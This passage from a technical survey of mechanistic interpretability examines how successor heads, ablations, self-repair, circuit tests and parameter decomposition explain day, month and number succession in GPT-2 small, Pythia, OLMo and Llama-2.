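But clearer circles did not fix the original model on their own. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into it, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size had a similarly small effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the circles must therefore have changed something else that the answers depend on. The conversion to months is a plausible candidate, because the original model often has the right sum and the wrong month. However, the copied circles held the starting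 month and the offset but not the sum, so this experiment doesn't identify the missing part.

All the calendar questions in these studies also count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not ask the model what month is four months before July, for example, or how many months separate July from September. Subtraction might use the same 28 neurons with a negative offset, or it might need different ones. If the model used a base-ten sum, going back four months from February would give 2 − 4 = −2, which it would then have to convert to October.

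## Testing whether the model uses the component

Head 9.1 of GPT-2 small ranks the right day above the other six on every prompt, but it may have little influence on the model's answer. Ameisen and Batson give several reasons why a head with a high successor score might not matter. It may not attend to the relevant token, or its output may be too small to change the logits much. It may also affect the answer mainly through later layers, in a way that has nothing to do with succession. A logit table can't rule these out, so researchers have to alter what the head does and measure how the model's answers change.

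### How much head 9.1 attends to the day

At the last position, head 9.1 puts an average of 0.21 of its attention on the day in the prompt, so it writes its next-day signal at about a fifth of the possible strength. The copying head 10.3 puts 0.71 of its attention on the day.

Gould and colleagues set the head's attention to 1 on the day and 0 on every other token, then ran the rest of the model as usual. This made the right answers more probable. They also tried each of the other positions in turn. For both heads, 9.1 and 10.3, only the position of the day was enough on its own.

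This is good evidence that the head gets its useful information from the day and that its output can help the model reach the answer. It is weaker evidence about the head's normal role, because the change makes the day's part of the output almost five times as large (1/0.21 ≈ 4.8) and removes any contribution from the marker at the start of the text.

Gould and colleagues suggest that the attention to the start marker could be a mistake, but the pattern is common. In three models with about 1 billion active parameters, Xu classifies between 54% and 78% of all heads as mainly attending to the first token. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing, and the first token may receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The value of 0.21 might therefore suit many kinds of text, and seven prompts aren't enough to show whether more attention to the day would help in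 general.

The word " tomorrow" affects this attention. Gould and colleagues measured the effect by adding multiples of the word's unembedding vector to the stream after layer 8:

| Multiple of the " tomorrow" vector | Attention of head 9.1 to the day |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.15 |
| 0 (no change) | 0.21 |
| +5 | 0.59 |
| +100 | 0.75 |

Subtracting the vector also made the right answers less probable. Removing " tomorrow" should on its own make them more probable, because it lowers the score of a competing word. The drop therefore suggests that the model also uses " tomorrow" for something else, plausibly to direct head 9.1 to the day. But every other component in layers 9 to 11 also receives the changed stream and could contribute to the drop. Holding the attention of head 9.1 at 0.21 while subtracting the vector would show how much of the drop comes from this head.

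### Replacing a head's output

Ablating a head means replacing its output, and there are three common replacements. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over other inputs, and resampling ablation uses the head's output on one other input.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give different results. If a head writes the same large vector on every prompt and later layers depend on it, zero ablation removes the vector and damages the model, even though the vector carries no information about the day. Mean ablation and resampling both leave the vector in place, but resampling can add misleading information. If we replace a successor head's output on the Monday prompt with its output on the Thursday prompt, we remove support for Tuesday and add support for Friday. Tuesday's lead over Friday then falls about twice as far as it would if we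 only removed the support for Tuesday.

Gould and colleagues compared zero ablation with two methods that each insert an average activation over 256 sentences. For "mean ablation", they made the sentences by replacing only the day with a random word, as in "If today is house, tomorrow is". For "random ablation", they replaced three words, as in "If dog is tree, her is". Despite its name, random ablation isn't resampling, because it inserts an average.

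Removing head 10.3 hurt the answers most under both averages. Removing it still hurt them considerably under zero ablation, but Gould and colleagues found that heads 0.8 and 11.0 appeared just as important there. This may be because those two heads write something the model needs whatever the day is. Heads 8.1, 8.6 and 8.8 seemed helpful under both averages but less clearly so under zero ablation. Most heads made little or no difference under mean ablation, and removing 8.9 or 10.7 improved the answers.

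Head 9.1, the only head with a perfect day table, is not among those that Gould and colleagues single out for a large effect. The head with the largest effect copies the day in the prompt, which is the wrong answer. They suggest that copying may help by pushing day words above irrelevant ones such as " tomorrow". If so, the result depends partly on their measure, the logit and probability of the right day. Copying can raise that probability by making all days more likely than other words. This would count for less in a measure that compares the right day with the other six.

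### Direct and indirect effects

A head's direct effect on an answer is what its own output adds to the answer's logit through the unembedding matrix. Its indirect effect comes from later components that read its output and change their own. The total effect combines the two, and ordinary ablation measures it because the later components run again on the changed stream:

change in logit = change in direct effect + change through later components

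In GPT-2 small, MLP 9's output directly favors the correct day more than any other MLP's output does. But when Gould and colleagues zero-ablated each MLP and measured the effect on the final answer, MLP 0 mattered most by a wide margin. Its effect must be largely indirect, because the heads that handle the day read a residual stream that MLP 0 has already changed.

A researcher can isolate a head's direct effect on the model's output by ablating the head while holding every later component at its original output. This avoids counting unrelated disruption in later layers, but it misses heads that work by passing information to later components. For example, a head that moves "Monday" to the position where a successor head reads it could be essential to the answer but have no direct effect.

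### Self-repair

Ablating a head can also make it look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single heads as well, and defined its size as

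self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, and replacing its output removes that contribution. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An ablation study that reported only the 0.2 drop would understate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

This quantity is the indirect effect from the previous equation. Rushing and Nanda count it as self-repair only when it offsets the loss. If a head helps the answer directly and removing it also makes later components work worse, the quantity is negative, and they call this downstream breakage.

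They replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, over 1 million tokens. For many heads in later layers, the right token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect on it, because other components compensated for the loss. This compensation was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head made the right token more likely. For some heads in Pythia-410M, they found no clear relation between direct effect and the result of ablation.

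Self-repair occurs even for heads in the last layer, where the final normalisation can cause it. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining logits grow. With S and S′ for the normalisation factor before and after the ablation,

new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit + change in direct effect)

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S was greater than S′ on 91% of these tokens under resampling ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore hide more of a head's effect than the other methods.

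A small change in the factor is enough to hide much of the effect of removing the head. Suppose Tuesday has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and S / S′ is 1.02. Without the head, Tuesday's logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a drop of only 0.21. If Wednesday has a logit of 13, to which the head contributes nothing, its logit rises to 13.26. Tuesday's lead therefore falls from 2 to 1.53, which is almost the full 0.5. Comparing two days thus avoids most of this kind of repair. The normalisation also can't change the order of the days, since it multiplies all their logits by the same positive number.

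Other components compensate more actively for a removed head. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write. When a head's output is removed, these neurons erase less, which offsets some of the loss. MLP 9 may do something similar if it lowers the score of the day in the prompt, because it would lower that score less after a copying head was removed.

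In a well-documented case, GPT-2 small must choose between two names, and three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the right name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

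Removing one head at a time from the intact model is a poor way to find these backups. Gong and colleagues measured how often a ranking puts a backup above a head that isn't one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single-head ablation scored 0.60, and the best gradient-based method they ran on the intact model scored 0.67. Their own method, which ranks heads by how much each head's effect grows when the three main heads are removed, scored 0.94. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads. When the three main heads were removed, holding the heads selected by their method at their original outputs sharply reduced the right name's lead, which confirms that the change in the selected heads accounts for much of the repair.

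The same method could help determine what head 9.1 does. Lan and colleagues suggested that it may only boost an answer that MLP 9 finds, or act as a backup. If it is a backup for MLP 9, removing it should have a much larger effect once MLP 9 is gone. If both are steps in one path, removing head 9.1 should then have a smaller effect, because removing MLP 9 already breaks that path.

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model. When the signal weakens, so does their opposition, and this looks like help. Complete removal can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that eases off, but partial removal can. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps and recorded each component's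 contribution to the answer:

contribution = constant + γ × dose

The dose is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal favours neither of two answers, and −1 when the signal has the value from a prompt with the opposite answer. A negative slope γ means the component works against the signal. On a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 selected components had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the two names, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

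These results favour gradual compensation over a sudden switch, at least on these two tasks. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. They selected the 81 components because they promote or suppress words for true and false, so the share with negative slopes may differ among other components.

The dose also helps explain why different types of ablation give different results. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the Monday prompt and 1 on the Thursday prompt. Changing the Monday activation to the midpoint, 2, removes the difference between the days (a dose of 0), and changing it to 1 substitutes the Thursday value (a dose of −1). Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the activation past the Thursday value as well as removing the information about Monday.

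### What a successor head does in ordinary text

A head that can perform succession on test prompts may usually do something else in ordinary text. Gould and colleagues measured how much the successor head of Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, reduces the model's loss on natural text. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the reduction, so most of the head's benefit came from something else.

The head also helps complete acronyms from the words they stand for, copies earlier tokens, and favours larger numbers over smaller ones. The preference for larger numbers matches the greater-than bias in the head's logit table. The acronym behaviour is more surprising, because the next letter depends on the words in the text and not on the order of the alphabet.

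The share can depend on how researchers remove the head and which effects they count, so Gould and colleagues also calculated it for direct, indirect and total effects, with both mean and resampling ablation. In a narrower test with 64 numbered-list prompts, where the model has to produce the next number, head 12.0 ranked first among the model's heads on every prompt. This is strong evidence that the model uses the head for succession when a prompt requires it, but the test doesn't cover the step from Sunday to Monday.

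Ablation results are hard to interpret when the head has several roles. Removing the head also impairs acronyms and copying, so the average damage over ordinary text overstates how much the model depends on succession. Measuring the damage only on calendar prompts doesn't show how often the model uses the head for the calendar in practice.

### Do different methods find the same heads?

Ameisen and Batson ranked their model's heads by successor score and by the effect of ablation. To measure that effect, they ran whole sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" through the model, mean-ablated one head at a time, and averaged the change in the logit of the correct successor. The three heads with the highest successor scores ranked first, third and fifth by ablation effect, so the model relies on them when it continues a sequence.

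The heads that ranked second and fourth in the ablation have low weights on the succession component. They are in layers 3 and 5, while the three successor heads are in layers 10, 11 and 13. Ameisen and Batson suggest that these earlier heads may affect where the successor heads attend, or may act through later MLPs. A search by successor score would miss both, although removing either one does more damage than removing the lowest-ranked of the three successor heads.

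They also tried attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of a replacement without running it:

estimated change in logit = gradient × (replacement output − original output)

The gradient measures how the logit responds to a very small change in the head's output. One backward pass gives the gradients for all heads, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each head. The top-scoring head was the same as in every other ranking, but agreement on the remaining heads was poor. Ameisen and Batson call this surprising and don't explain it. One likely reason is that ablation replaces a head's whole output, and the model doesn't respond linearly to such a large change. When a gradient estimate and an ablation disagree, the ablation is the better guide to the total effect, though self-repair can still distort its result.

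Papers also differ in how they measure the successor score, so comparisons between them need care. Tigges and colleagues had to write their own version because the original code wasn't public, and they tested it on numbers, days and months, but not on the letters and ordinals in the original list. A head could therefore qualify under one version and not the other.

### Selecting heads by their attention

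Xu's June 2026 study is the strongest warning against inferring a head's role from where it attends. For each of four tasks in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, Xu scored the heads by how selectively they attend to the position that seems most relevant, mean-ablated the top five, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

For succession, the relevant position was the current token, the last item shown. OLMo-1B's top candidate gives that token 98% of its attention, and OLMoE's gives it 95%. Pythia-1B's top candidate attends mostly to the previous token, but it still qualified because its attention to the current token was 9.5 times the baseline for other positions.

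| | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Change after removing the five candidates | −38 points | −81 points | −2 points |
| Average change after removing five random heads | −21 points | −58 points | −21 points |
| Standard deviation over ten random sets | 30 points | 18 points | 32 points |

The comparison depends heavily on which random sets of heads are removed. In Pythia-1B, Xu's first random set lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, which made the candidates look eleven times as important. Across ten random sets, the change ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of one, and removing the candidates lowered accuracy by less than one standard deviation more than the average random set did. Xu treats the random comparison as weak evidence for heads in the earliest layers, such as OLMo-1B's candidates, because removing almost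 any five heads there disrupts how the model processes its input.

Removing the heads that attend to the previous token greatly reduced accuracy in OLMoE and lowered it by 28 points in Pythia-1B. In OLMoE, this group of heads also had the largest effect on two other tasks, and Xu proposes that models of OLMoE's type build such abilities on these heads. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on one such model and three tasks.

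The other tasks include clearer cases of heads that attend selectively but don't play the expected role. In the task with two names, five heads in Pythia-1B attend strongly to the right name, but removing them raised accuracy by 7 points. In another task, the model reads where two people live and has to give the city of one of them. Removing the five heads that Xu selected raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them also helped. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token. The heads' attention to the city seems to be a side effect of a different role.

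Xu sorts the outcomes for selected heads into five categories: primary cause of a behaviour, secondary cause, correlate (the heads have the right pattern but don't drive the answer), interferer (removing them helps), and null result (they are no different from random heads). No two of the twelve combinations of four tasks and three models had the same main group of heads with a similar effect. A circuit found in one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even when both give the same answers.

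Accuracy can also miss an effect. Xu removed the five OLMo-1B heads selected for the task of predicting a war's end year, which must come after its start year. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but the lead of valid years over invalid ones fell by about 2 logits. Likewise, GPT-2 small could still get all seven day prompts right after an ablation that halved the correct day's lead.

Xu reports a baseline in which GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on a very similar task. Xu doesn't explain the difference, so Xu's exact numbers call for some caution.

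For successor heads, the main limitation is that Xu selects heads by attention, while the original definition uses the OV circuit. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) avoids this confusion by calling a local attention pattern "successor-like" and stating that the term doesn't assume a head increments anything. Xu shows that selecting heads by attention is unreliable, but doesn't test whether heads with high successor scores matter in these three models.

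They also provide little evidence about the calendar. If each of Xu's 118 prompts shows five items and asks for the sixth, 94 use numbers, five use ordinals, and only 19 use days or months. An ablation that made every calendar answer wrong without changing the others would lower accuracy by at most 16 points, less than the average drop from removing five random heads.

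## From one component to the whole circuit

A logit table describes what one head or MLP writes, and an ablation measures how much the model depends on it. Claiming a circuit means also identifying the components that supply its input and those that use its output, and asserting that the whole set reproduces the model's behaviour. For head 9.1, a full account would explain what prepares the vector for " Monday", what directs the head's attention to it, and how " Tuesday" ends up ranked above the unrelated words that the head also promotes.

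### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests when they studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. To run a circuit C on its own, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, and left the MLPs unchanged. F(C) is the average lead of the right answer over the wrong one in this reduced model, and F(M) is the same lead in the full model M.

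A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. It is complete if the circuit and the model also react alike when both lose the same components, which means that

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every set K of components in the circuit. It is minimal if every component matters in at least some situation. For each component v, there must be a set K of other components for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

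is large.

Suppose a model has three heads. Heads A and B each map a day to the next day, and either one alone is enough to give the correct day a lead of 4. Head D outputs no information about the day.

| Circuit | Lead of the right day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | Not faithful, because the full model has a lead of 4 |
| A | 4 | Faithful but not complete, because without A the circuit has a lead of 0 and the model still has 4 |
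| A, B and D | 4 | Faithful and complete but not minimal, because removing D never changes the lead |
| A and B | 4 | Passes all three tests |

Removing A from the last circuit changes nothing while B is present, but lowers the lead from 4 to 0 once B is gone. The minimality test therefore allows researchers to remove other components first. The full model always passes the faithfulness and completeness tests, so without the minimality test the whole network would count as a circuit.

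The full model's lead is 3.56. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads keeps 87% of it, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit that omits the backup heads has a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness alone would favour it. But when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the full model kept much more of its lead than the simpler circuit did.

A complete test of 26 heads would require about 67 million sets of heads, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tested a sample. Its circuit, the best known in GPT-2 small, did well on random sets and whole classes of heads. But it failed the hardest version of the completeness test, a search for the worst sets, which found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead.

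Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they expected more errors on passages that repeat both names. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of such passages without knowing the circuit.

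### Reducing GPT-2 small to four components

Gould and colleagues looked for a small set of components that could answer the seven "tomorrow" prompts. They started by mean-ablating everything except the successor head 9.1 and the copying head 10.3. The top tokens of these two heads stayed almost the same. This is not very surprising, because ablating other heads doesn't remove the embedding of " Monday" from its own position, where both heads read it.

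The answers were still poor because the two heads only add their outputs to the residual stream, and after so much ablation the rest of the stream at the last position outweighed them. Adding heads 8.1, 8.6 and 8.8 made the stream less harmful and the right days more probable. However, Gould and colleagues measured these probabilities after layer 10, which leaves out the last layer, and that layer makes the right day less probable in the intact model.

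Gould and colleagues then switched to random ablation, in which the averages no longer contain the words "today" and "tomorrow". Heads 9.1 and 10.3 again kept their top tokens, but the set of five heads worked less well, and they added another copying head, 6.9. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from information about time in the earlier averages.

In the next tests, the unembedding step received only the sum of the outputs from heads 9.1 and 10.3, without the rest of the residual stream. Both heads still took their input from the earlier layers. The final version also included MLP 9's output in the sum.

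| Source of the two heads' input | Attention | MLP 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 8, heads random-ablated | Computed by the heads | No | Fairly good on six prompts, fails on Sunday |
| Layers 0 to 8, heads zero-ablated | Computed by the heads | No | Poor |
| Layers 0 to 8, heads zero-ablated | Fixed on the day | No | Much better |
| Layer 0, heads zero-ablated | Fixed on the day | No | Fails on Monday and Sunday |
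| Layer 0, heads zero-ablated | Fixed on the day | Yes | Right on all seven prompts |

The final set is MLP 0, heads 9.1 and 10.3, and MLP 9. Before MLP 9 joins, the calculation is short enough to write down. If we leave out the normalisation before each head,

logits = W_U N(S₉.₁ x + S₁₀.₃ x), where x = e + MLP₀(e)

Here e is the embedding of the day plus its position vector, N is the final normalisation, and each S is a head's OV matrix. This is almost the sum of two logit tables made from the weights, one for each head. The main difference is that x keeps the original embedding, which the effective OV circuit drops. The reduced model is therefore closer to a weight table than to the running model. It adds a copying head to the table for head 9.1, along with an MLP that changes the balance between the two heads.

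That balance matters most for Sunday, the prompt that tests whether the sequence returns to Monday. This prompt failed in two of the setups. In the second, Gould and colleagues found that the logit of Sunday itself was too high, and they suggested that head 10.3 copies too strongly. Head 9.1 ranks Monday first when the model runs normally, but a strong enough copying signal can outweigh its output. Successor heads also have a greater-than bias, which works against Monday after Sunday and could explain why Sunday is among the first days to fail.

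### Months and numbers

The same four components completed 11 of the 12 month prompts, including answering December with January, when Gould and colleagues fixed the attention on the month. The one miss was " Aug" for " August". Nobody had used the months to choose the components, so the month results are better evidence than the results for the seven days, which guided every step of the search.

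For numbers, head 9.1 worked without head 10.3 or MLP 9. With its attention fixed on the number, it got 83 of 100 prompts right and gave the correct number an average probability of 0.74. Gould and colleagues think head 9.1 is more confident with numbers because numbers are more common in text than calendar words.

The intact model did badly on the same prompts, even for numbers up to 10. Gould and colleagues consider this an advantage of the circuit, which can do a task once the noisy parts of the model are removed. But the circuit isn't faithful on these prompts, because a faithful circuit would reproduce the model's mistakes. The result is good evidence of what the weights of head 9.1 can do with a number, but it doesn't explain what GPT-2 small does with one.

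### What the four components leave out

The tests show that these parts are sufficient for the seven days once someone sets the attention by hand. This is a weaker result than Gould and colleagues' summary, which says that two heads perform the majority of the behaviour. The intact head 9.1 gives only about a fifth of its attention to the day, and the reduced model has nothing to direct even that much. When Gould and colleagues zero-ablated the earlier heads and let the two main heads compute their own attention, the attention pattern collapsed. So at least some of the earlier heads must help the main heads find the day, and the final set includes none of them.

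Fixing the attention also means that the two heads read only the day, not the word "tomorrow", so they would write the same vectors if the prompt said "If today is Monday, yesterday was". The intact model must get the direction from something this setup leaves out. A simple way to look for it would be to test the intact model on "yesterday" prompts and find which components change their output.

A component can also be able to produce the answer without being the reason the model produces it. In the invented model, head A is sufficient, but so is head B. With four components, there are only 16 possible sets K to remove from both the circuit and the model, so a researcher could run the whole completeness test. The case where K contains all four would be particularly useful, although removing MLP 0 would also break other things because it affects so much of the model.

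It is also unclear whether the circuit is minimal. MLP 9 is necessary in the final setup, since two prompts fail without it. But if MLP 9 helps with Sunday by correcting head 10.3, leaving out head 10.3 might work just as well. However, head 10.3 may be needed to rank the days above the unrelated words that head 9.1 promotes.

### Circuits shared by numbers and months

Lan and colleagues studied prompts that show several items in order, which gives the model more to work with than a single day. They compared numerals, number words and months, with items from 1 to 12 placed in short texts about when people were born or things were lost. Their method for GPT-2 small had five steps:

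1. Collect 1,536 prompts for each task that the model answers correctly.
2. Measure the lead of the next item over the last item shown, as a percentage of the intact model's lead.
3. Start with all heads and MLPs, and go from the last layer to the first. Replace each component with its average over prompts with the items in random order, and leave it out of the circuit if the score stays at 80% or more.
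4. Go from the first layer to the last in the same way, and repeat both sweeps until there is nothing left to remove.
5. Test the connections between the remaining components by replacing what one component passes to another, and drop those that the circuit doesn't need.

Because the replacement prompts contain items of the same type, the averages still encode that the text is about months. The method therefore finds components that handle the order, but can miss those that only identify the type of sequence.

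Five heads stood out, although one of them, head 1.5, is not in the months circuit. Each cell below gives two percentage drops in performance, the first when Lan and colleagues removed the head from the combined circuit for the three tasks, and the second when they removed it from the intact model.

| Head | Proposed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detects repeated tokens | 44 / 5 | 79 / 92 | 52 / 30 |
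| 1.5 | Links items of the same type | 28 / 14 | 19 / 38 | – / 13 |
| 4.4 | Links items that are in order | 33 / 13 | 34 / 52 | 73 / 54 |
| 7.11 | Carries this to the last position | 42 / 47 | 45 / 62 | 45 / 47 |
| 9.1 | Promotes the next item | 35 / 9 | 28 / 30 | 43 / 44 |

The roles of heads 1.5 and 4.4 come from comparing their attention on a prompt with months in order but numerals out of order. The numerals still attended to each other in head 1.5, but only the months did in head 4.4. Lan and colleagues propose that these heads detect the sequence, head 7.11 moves that information to the last position, and head 9.1 then attends to the most recent item. This partly explains how head 9.1 finds the item to increment. It may not apply to "If today is Monday", which contains no sequence for head 4.4 to detect.

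Comparing the two numbers in each cell also gives a small test of completeness. For months, removing head 9.1 hurts the circuit and the model about equally. For numerals, removing it lowers the circuit's performance by 35% but the model's by only 9%, so the intact model has another way to continue numerals. Lan and colleagues suggest backup paths as one explanation.

Running each circuit on the other tasks gives a measure of how much they share:

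| Circuit | Numerals task | Number words task | Months task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Choosing between two names | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The circuits for numerals and number words also work on months, but the months circuit keeps less than half of the performance on numerals or number words. So the tasks share some components but not all. The two circuits that score above 100% again do better than the full model, probably because some of the heads they leave out normally make the correct answer less likely. Since the sequences only increase from 1 to 12, the prompts apparently never test the return from December to January.

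### How head 9.1 contributes to months

Head 9.1 has a successor score of 87% on numerals and 91% on number words, compared with an average of 3% over all heads in each case. It also has a copy score of 59%. Its successor and copy scores can both be high because Lan and colleagues count any token among the head's top five outputs.

When given a month, head 9.1 doesn't seem to output months at all in this test. For 31% of months, it outputs the next rank instead, such as "third" for "February", and no other head does this. Yet removing head 9.1 lowers performance on months by more than 40%. A logit table limited to the twelve months would not explain how "third" helps. MLP 9 might combine the rank with the information that the text is about months to produce "March".

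This would fit Lan and colleagues' view that MLP 9 is mainly responsible for finding the next item. Removing it from the intact model lowers performance by 71% for numerals and 84% for the other two tasks. In the number sequence "six seven eight nine", the top token after MLP 9 is "10", and it becomes "ten" only after the last MLP. This also suggests that the model can find the next position in the sequence before the right form of the word.

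However, the drop after removing MLP 9 is still consistent with Gould and colleagues' view that this MLP mainly lowers the score of the item already shown. Lan and colleagues measure how far the next item's score exceeds that of the last item shown. An MLP that only lowered the last item's score would widen this gap, so removing it would shrink the gap.

The choice of measure may also partly explain why head 10.3 is in the day circuit but in none of Lan and colleagues' three circuits. Lan and colleagues measured the next item's lead over the last item shown, and a copying head reduces that lead by raising the last item's score. Gould and colleagues measured the probability of the right day, which copying can increase.

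### The same roles in Llama-2-7B

In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, Lan and colleagues found three heads that matter for all three tasks. Head 5.25 links items in order, as head 4.4 does in GPT-2 small. Head 20.17 attends to the most recent item and has a successor score of 33%, compared with an average of 0.5%. Removing it lowers performance by 57% for numerals, 40% for number words and 27% for months. The role of head 16.0 is unclear. These three heads are far from a complete account, because the full circuits have 80 to 100 components and most of the MLPs are necessary.

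Lan and colleagues also tested whether the three heads matter for calendar sums such as "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?" Zero-ablating the heads made 16 of 43 previously correct answers wrong (37%), compared with 13% for three random heads. It changed the August answer from May to November. For questions about dates, ablating the three heads made 24% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 9% for random heads.

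This evidence links succession to calendar arithmetic only loosely, because the heads could help the model identify the starting month without taking part in the addition. Lan and colleagues call the evidence relatively weak because removing any three heads noticeably hurts performance.

Removing all of the roughly 80 to 90 heads in one of the circuits had much larger effects. The model then failed on at least 98% of the two-digit additions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 33% after removing 100 random heads. When asked to list the months, the model without the months circuit gave February twice, then jumped from May to August and gave August twice. Of 50 random sets of 86 heads, 47 could be removed without disturbing the order. The circuit heads are clearly important for ordered lists and arithmetic, but removing so many at once shows little about what each head does.

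### Attribution graphs

Gould et al. and Lan et al. chose a behaviour first and then removed parts of the model. An attribution graph instead traces how the features active on one prompt contribute to the model's answer. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers replace the MLPs with sparse networks that imitate them, called transcoders, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. This makes the model linear around that prompt, so they can calculate how much each token embedding or feature adds to each later feature and to the logits.

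A single prompt can involve thousands of features. The method in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the 7,500 most influential ones, adds nodes for what the transcoders don't reproduce, and removes weak connections. The calculation takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

The example closest to the day prompts is Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. It trains transcoders on GPT-2 small and tests them on predicting the end year of a war, a task for which Hanna and colleagues had already found a circuit that relies heavily on MLPs. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) applies similar graphs to facts that changed between 2020 and 2024. It looks for features that recur across prompts about the same year, then ablates and steers them. Both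 study years, which, unlike days of the week, don't form a cycle.

For the day prompts, a graph could add the features that head 9.1 carries from " Monday" to the last position, and those in MLP 9 that raise " Tuesday" or lower " Monday". That might settle what MLP 9 does. A researcher would need to make a separate graph for each day and check whether Sunday uses the same features as the others. But the graph takes the attention patterns as given, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also describes. Like the four-component circuit, it therefore can't explain why head 9.1 attends to the day.

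### Sparse weights and parameter decomposition

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to isolate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forces most of a model's weights to be zero. On the paper's tasks, the resulting circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing only a circuit's few nodes severely damages performance. This tests whether the nodes are necessary, whereas Gould and colleagues tested whether their four components were sufficient.

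*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. If a sparse model learned the days, a researcher could check whether each step from one day to the next has its own weights or shares them with other steps. A logit table can't show this, because a list and a more regular method can produce the same 49 logits.

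However, the answer would apply only to the sparse model, and GPT-2 small might work differently. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* partly addresses this by training the sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one. Linear maps between their activations, called bridges, allow layers from the two models to be used together.

Parameter decomposition writes the original model's weights as a sum of simpler pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions: the pieces must add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For the days, this could separate the part of a successor head that increments words from the parts that copy tokens or complete acronyms. A logit table for the incrementing part alone would describe succession without the head's other roles.

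Goodfire's *Interpreting LM parameters* applies a newer version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. During training, an adversary searches for the ablations under which the decomposition does worst. Wang and colleagues also searched for damaging removals, but only after they had chosen their circuit. In an announcement carried in May by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the developers express some doubt that the subnetworks most other methods find are faithful. A comment under the announcement, *Interpreting language model parameters*, suggests that the developers' own method has more trouble separating circuits that the model uses on nearly all text. This should be less of a problem for calendar words, which are fairly rare.

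The method also covers the QK circuit, so it could help explain how a head finds the day. The full paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), describes editing weights by hand to change the model's algorithm. A similar edit could test how GPT-2 small stores the order of the days. If each pair of days is stored separately, it should be possible to make Sunday lead to Wednesday without affecting the other six days. If all seven steps share the same weights, changing one should disturb the rest.

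In the four-layer model, each piece of the attention layers typically spans several heads. If the same is true of GPT-2 small, a logit table for head 9.1 would combine parts of several mechanisms, and the rest of the successor mechanism would be in other heads.
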